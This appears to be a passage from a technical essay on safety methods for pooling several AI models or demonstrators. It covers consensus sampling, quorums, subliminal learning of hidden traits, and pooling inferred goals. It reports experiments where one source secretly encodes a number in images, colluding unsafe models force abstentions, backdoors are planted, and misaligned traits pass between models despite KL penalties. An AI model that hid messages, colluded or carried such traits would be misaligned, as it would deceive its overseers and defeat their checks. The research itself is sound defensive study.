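Each attempt proposes an output y with probability equal to the average of the probabilities that the k models give it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest of those probabilities. The chance that one attempt returns an output in a harmful set U is therefore at most the average risk of any s models, including the s safest. Allowing up to R attempts multiplies that chance by at most R, so the total risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The probability of abstaining is $(1-Z)^R$, where Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other method has both a lower abstention rate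 and a better worst-case guarantee.

When s = 1, the program assigns each output the lowest probability any model assigns it, much as the pessimistic imitator does with its hypotheses about one demonstrator.

With the three models that phone, email and write, setting s = 2 and R = 1 makes the program pay the unverified account 0.1% of the time and abstain otherwise, so it is no longer reckless but is now useless. Raising R would slowly make it reckless again, which is why the guarantee weakens as R grows.

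With the 100 demonstrators and s = 99, the risk is at most R times 0.0001. If the demonstrators otherwise behave alike, the program accepts a proposed harmful action 9% of the time and almost always accepts any other action. With one attempt, it therefore abstains only about once in 1,000 decisions. Using this program as the reference policy for a 0.01-quantilizer would lower the bound on harm from 0.11 to about 0.01.

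The next table gives the probability of harm as the number of careless demonstrators grows, assuming they all agree about everything else. The consensus sampling figures are for one attempt.

| Rule | 1 careless | 30 careless | 60 careless | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.0011 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.1 |
| Geometric pool | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
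| Consensus sampling, s = 99 | 0.0001 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.1 |
| Consensus sampling, s = 40 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Choosing s too high is dangerous. With s = 99 and 30 careless demonstrators, consensus sampling is hardly better than averaging. A low s is safer and adds few abstentions here because the demonstrators' harmless behaviour is so similar. If their habits varied more, a low s would make the program abstain much more often.

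In Kalai and colleagues' main experiment, three sources generated images from the same 30 prompts using one image model, and one source secretly encoded a made-up credit card number in each of its images. The images looked ordinary. Picking a source at random would pass on the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never did so in the 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of them with one attempt and in none with four.

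The test was easy, as the paper acknowledges, because the dishonest source gave all its probability to its own image and so stood out. Another test used three simulated sources of random 64-bit strings, one of which hid a message. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much better than short ones, because the honest sources often produced a message of one or two bits by chance.

### Why careful models may not overlap

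The need for overlap is the main practical obstacle. With three models, two of them safe, an overlap of 0.2 between the safe pair limits the abstention rate to at most $0.9^R$ after $R$ attempts. Getting this bound below 5% takes 29 attempts, and the guaranteed upper bound on risk is then 29 times the safe models' average risk.

Overlap shrinks quickly as outputs get longer. Suppose two safe models must choose between two equally good wordings at several points in a text. One picks the first wording 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap is 80% for one choice but about 4% for 100 independent choices. If the third model never produced any of the same texts, the program would need about 135 attempts to abstain less than 5% of the time.

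The fall may be slower in practice, because a good language model tends to continue in the style of the text so far. Kalai and colleagues also suggest having a small, less capable model write every answer, with large models providing only short hints. Overlap is much easier to get when there are few possible answers, so the method suits an agent choosing between phoning a supplier and paying better than one writing a report. But the guarantee applies to one output at a time, so the risk still accumulates over a long task.

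*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable to unsafe models that work together. Such models can make the program reject safe outputs by giving them very low probabilities. The paper proposes recording the rejected outputs and returning one if every attempt fails, so that the program always answers. In the paper's experiments, this produced far more answers from safe models.

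The repair seems a poor choice where mistakes are serious. The published figures imply that it also passed on answers from unsafe models about twice as often as the original, because the original abstained in most of the difficult cases. An agent that can hand a decision to a person has little reason to stop abstaining.

### Knowledge that only one expert has

Suppose the unusual action is useful. One clerk has learned to look up new suppliers in the company register and does so with probability 0.1, while the other 99 do so with probability 0.0001. These probabilities are the same as for the harmful action, and every rule depends only on the probabilities, so the geometric pool, the median and consensus sampling would suppress the useful check as thoroughly as they suppressed the harmful action.

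Kalai and colleagues accept this cost because, they argue, a lone brilliant model could also be the malicious one. Their example is a random-number generator approved by the American standards body NIST. It seemed the best design available, but years later it emerged that the National Security Agency had built a back door into it.

Requiring agreement can also block ordinary work when demonstrators have different jobs. If clerk A only adds suppliers and clerk B only pays them, an agent that may do only what both clerks do can do neither. This stops it from inventing a supplier and paying it, but also from adding or paying a genuine one.

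Narang and colleagues relax the requirement with a *quorum*, which keeps a behaviour if enough models share it, even if some don't. This works as long as more models share the useful behaviour than share any one harmful behaviour. Knowledge that only one expert has can't meet that condition, so designers need another way to recognise it. Reviewers could look at each demonstrator's most unusual actions and add the good ones to the reference policy by hand.

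### Flaws that demonstrators share

The last column of the table is the same for every rule because, if all the demonstrators take the harmful action with probability 0.1, any pool of them does too. Agreement is good evidence of safety only if the demonstrators would make different mistakes. If a hundred clerks learned the job from the same careless manager, their agreement is closer to evidence from one demonstrator than from a hundred.

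AI models share flaws for similar reasons. Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts that defeat one model's safety training also work on many others, so consensus sampling would help little against those prompts. It should work better against a back door, because an attacker would have to plant it in more than k − s of the models.

Models can also pick up flaws from one another in ways that are hard to detect. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that isn't a plain list of numbers and train a student model on the rest. The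 student often starts naming the same animal as its favourite. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could spread in a similar way, and that traits could pass through code and written reasoning as well as through numbers.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic result and found that sequences of chess moves could also transmit preferences, though less strongly than numbers. In the most striking case, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. But one of the three models they tested showed almost no effect, and some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

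Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. They found that the effect peaked at a certain add-on size and largely disappeared if the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing.

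Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. When they adjusted the learning rate for each size of add-on, the peak disappeared and smaller add-ons transmitted more. After training on about 26,000 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose whole network was trained. Training the whole network could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data.

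Their results matter for anchoring because staying close to a reference model didn't keep the traits out. In a related experiment, they selected pairs of answers that subtly favoured a hidden trait and trained a student to prefer one answer in each pair. The trait didn't transfer with a weak KL penalty, and strengthening the penalty increased the transfer. They suggest that regularisation favours simple changes to a model, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be simpler than learning the details of its data. That explanation is tentative, but the result is a reason not to assume that a strong KL penalty will keep hidden traits out.

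For a group of models, it matters whether traits spread between models with different origins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences in either direction between two unrelated model families. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker than when teacher and student shared a base model. Among small models trained on number sequences, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher developed a stronger preference than every comparison student. The median rise for those students was 35 percentage points. When the base models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did so, and the median rise was 0.8 points.

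Different origins gave less protection when the students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. In that experiment, a preference for bears spread in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Most of these models were small and the preference is harmless, so the results may not carry over to dangerous traits in large models. Still, designers who want independent demonstrators should find out which other models produced each one's training data, because models from different companies could have learned from the same teacher.

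Requiring models to agree can protect against subliminal learning if their hidden traits differ. Narang and colleagues trained two models to end their answers with a joke, and used number sequences to give one a hidden preference for pandas and the other a hidden preference for eagles. They then had the two models generate new answers together, using rules that keep only what the models share.

One of these rules starts from the base model's probabilities and makes only the smallest change that all the trained models share. If training raised the probability of a word from 0.5 to 0.8 in one model and to 0.6 in the other, the rule raises it to 0.6. If training raised it in one model and lowered it in the other, the rule leaves it at 0.5. The rule then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

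A fresh model trained on the new answers kept the joke and mostly lost the animal preferences. If both teachers had preferred pandas, the method could not have distinguished that preference from the joke. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), the method helps when a minority of the datasets carry a trait but doesn't prevent subliminal learning from any one of them.

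### Pooling goals instead of actions

All of these rules combine what demonstrators do. Designers could instead try to infer what the demonstrators want from their behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, and combine that. In their survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) list "Who should demonstrate?" among the basic questions and observe that many methods assume a single expert.

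Pooling goals can produce quite different behaviour from pooling actions. Suppose 1% of invoices are fraudulent, and a clerk phones the supplier whenever the expected loss exceeds what the clerk thinks a call costs. Clerk A puts the cost at £1 and phones about any invoice over £100. Clerk B puts it at £19 and phones about any over £1,900. An agent following a linear pool of their actions, with equal weights, would phone about each invoice between these amounts with a probability of one half, whatever its size. An agent pursuing the average of their goals would put the cost at £10 and phone about every invoice over £1,000 and none below, which is a more coherent policy and a sensible compromise between the two clerks.

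However, an average of goals can be more sensitive to one careless person than an average of actions. If 99 clerks put the cost of a call at £1 and one puts it at £10,000, the average is about £101. The agent would then phone only about invoices over £10,100, even though 99 of the 100 clerks phone about anything over £100. With a linear pool, the careless clerk would make the agent miss only 1% of the calls. Taking the median of the goals would solve the problem in this example.

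Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) study a case without such outliers in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*. They assume that all the teachers' goals are noisy copies of one underlying goal, and that each teacher acts perfectly on their own version. Each goal is a set of weights on measurable features of behaviour, such as money lost and time spent. The algorithms they study find a policy whose average features match those of the teachers. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, this policy gets about as much reward as following a teacher picked at random for each episode.

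A random teacher provably does reasonably well on the underlying goal when the noise is small. The shortfall grows with the noise and the number of features, and adding more teachers doesn't necessarily remove it. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than the random teacher, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a single decision with several options. Two different underlying goals make different options best but produce exactly the same mixture of choices among the teachers, so no algorithm can tell from the records which goal is the true one.

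Picking a teacher at random for each episode is the same as using a linear pool, so in the worst case inferring goals gives no better result than averaging behaviour. It can do better in easier cases, and its clear advantage is that a goal can apply to situations the records don't cover. For example, clerks who have never seen a foreign invoice still want to pay the right supplier.

But an agent that only pursues an inferred goal is no longer anchored to a reference policy. If the inferred goal leaves out something the clerks care about, the agent has the same incentive to exploit the gap as it would with any other proxy reward. Inferring goals also doesn't correct flaws the clerks share. If every clerk skips a check because the office is busy, the algorithm will infer that the check isn't worth making. It is safer to use the inferred goal as a better reward for an agent that still has to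 stay close to a reference policy.
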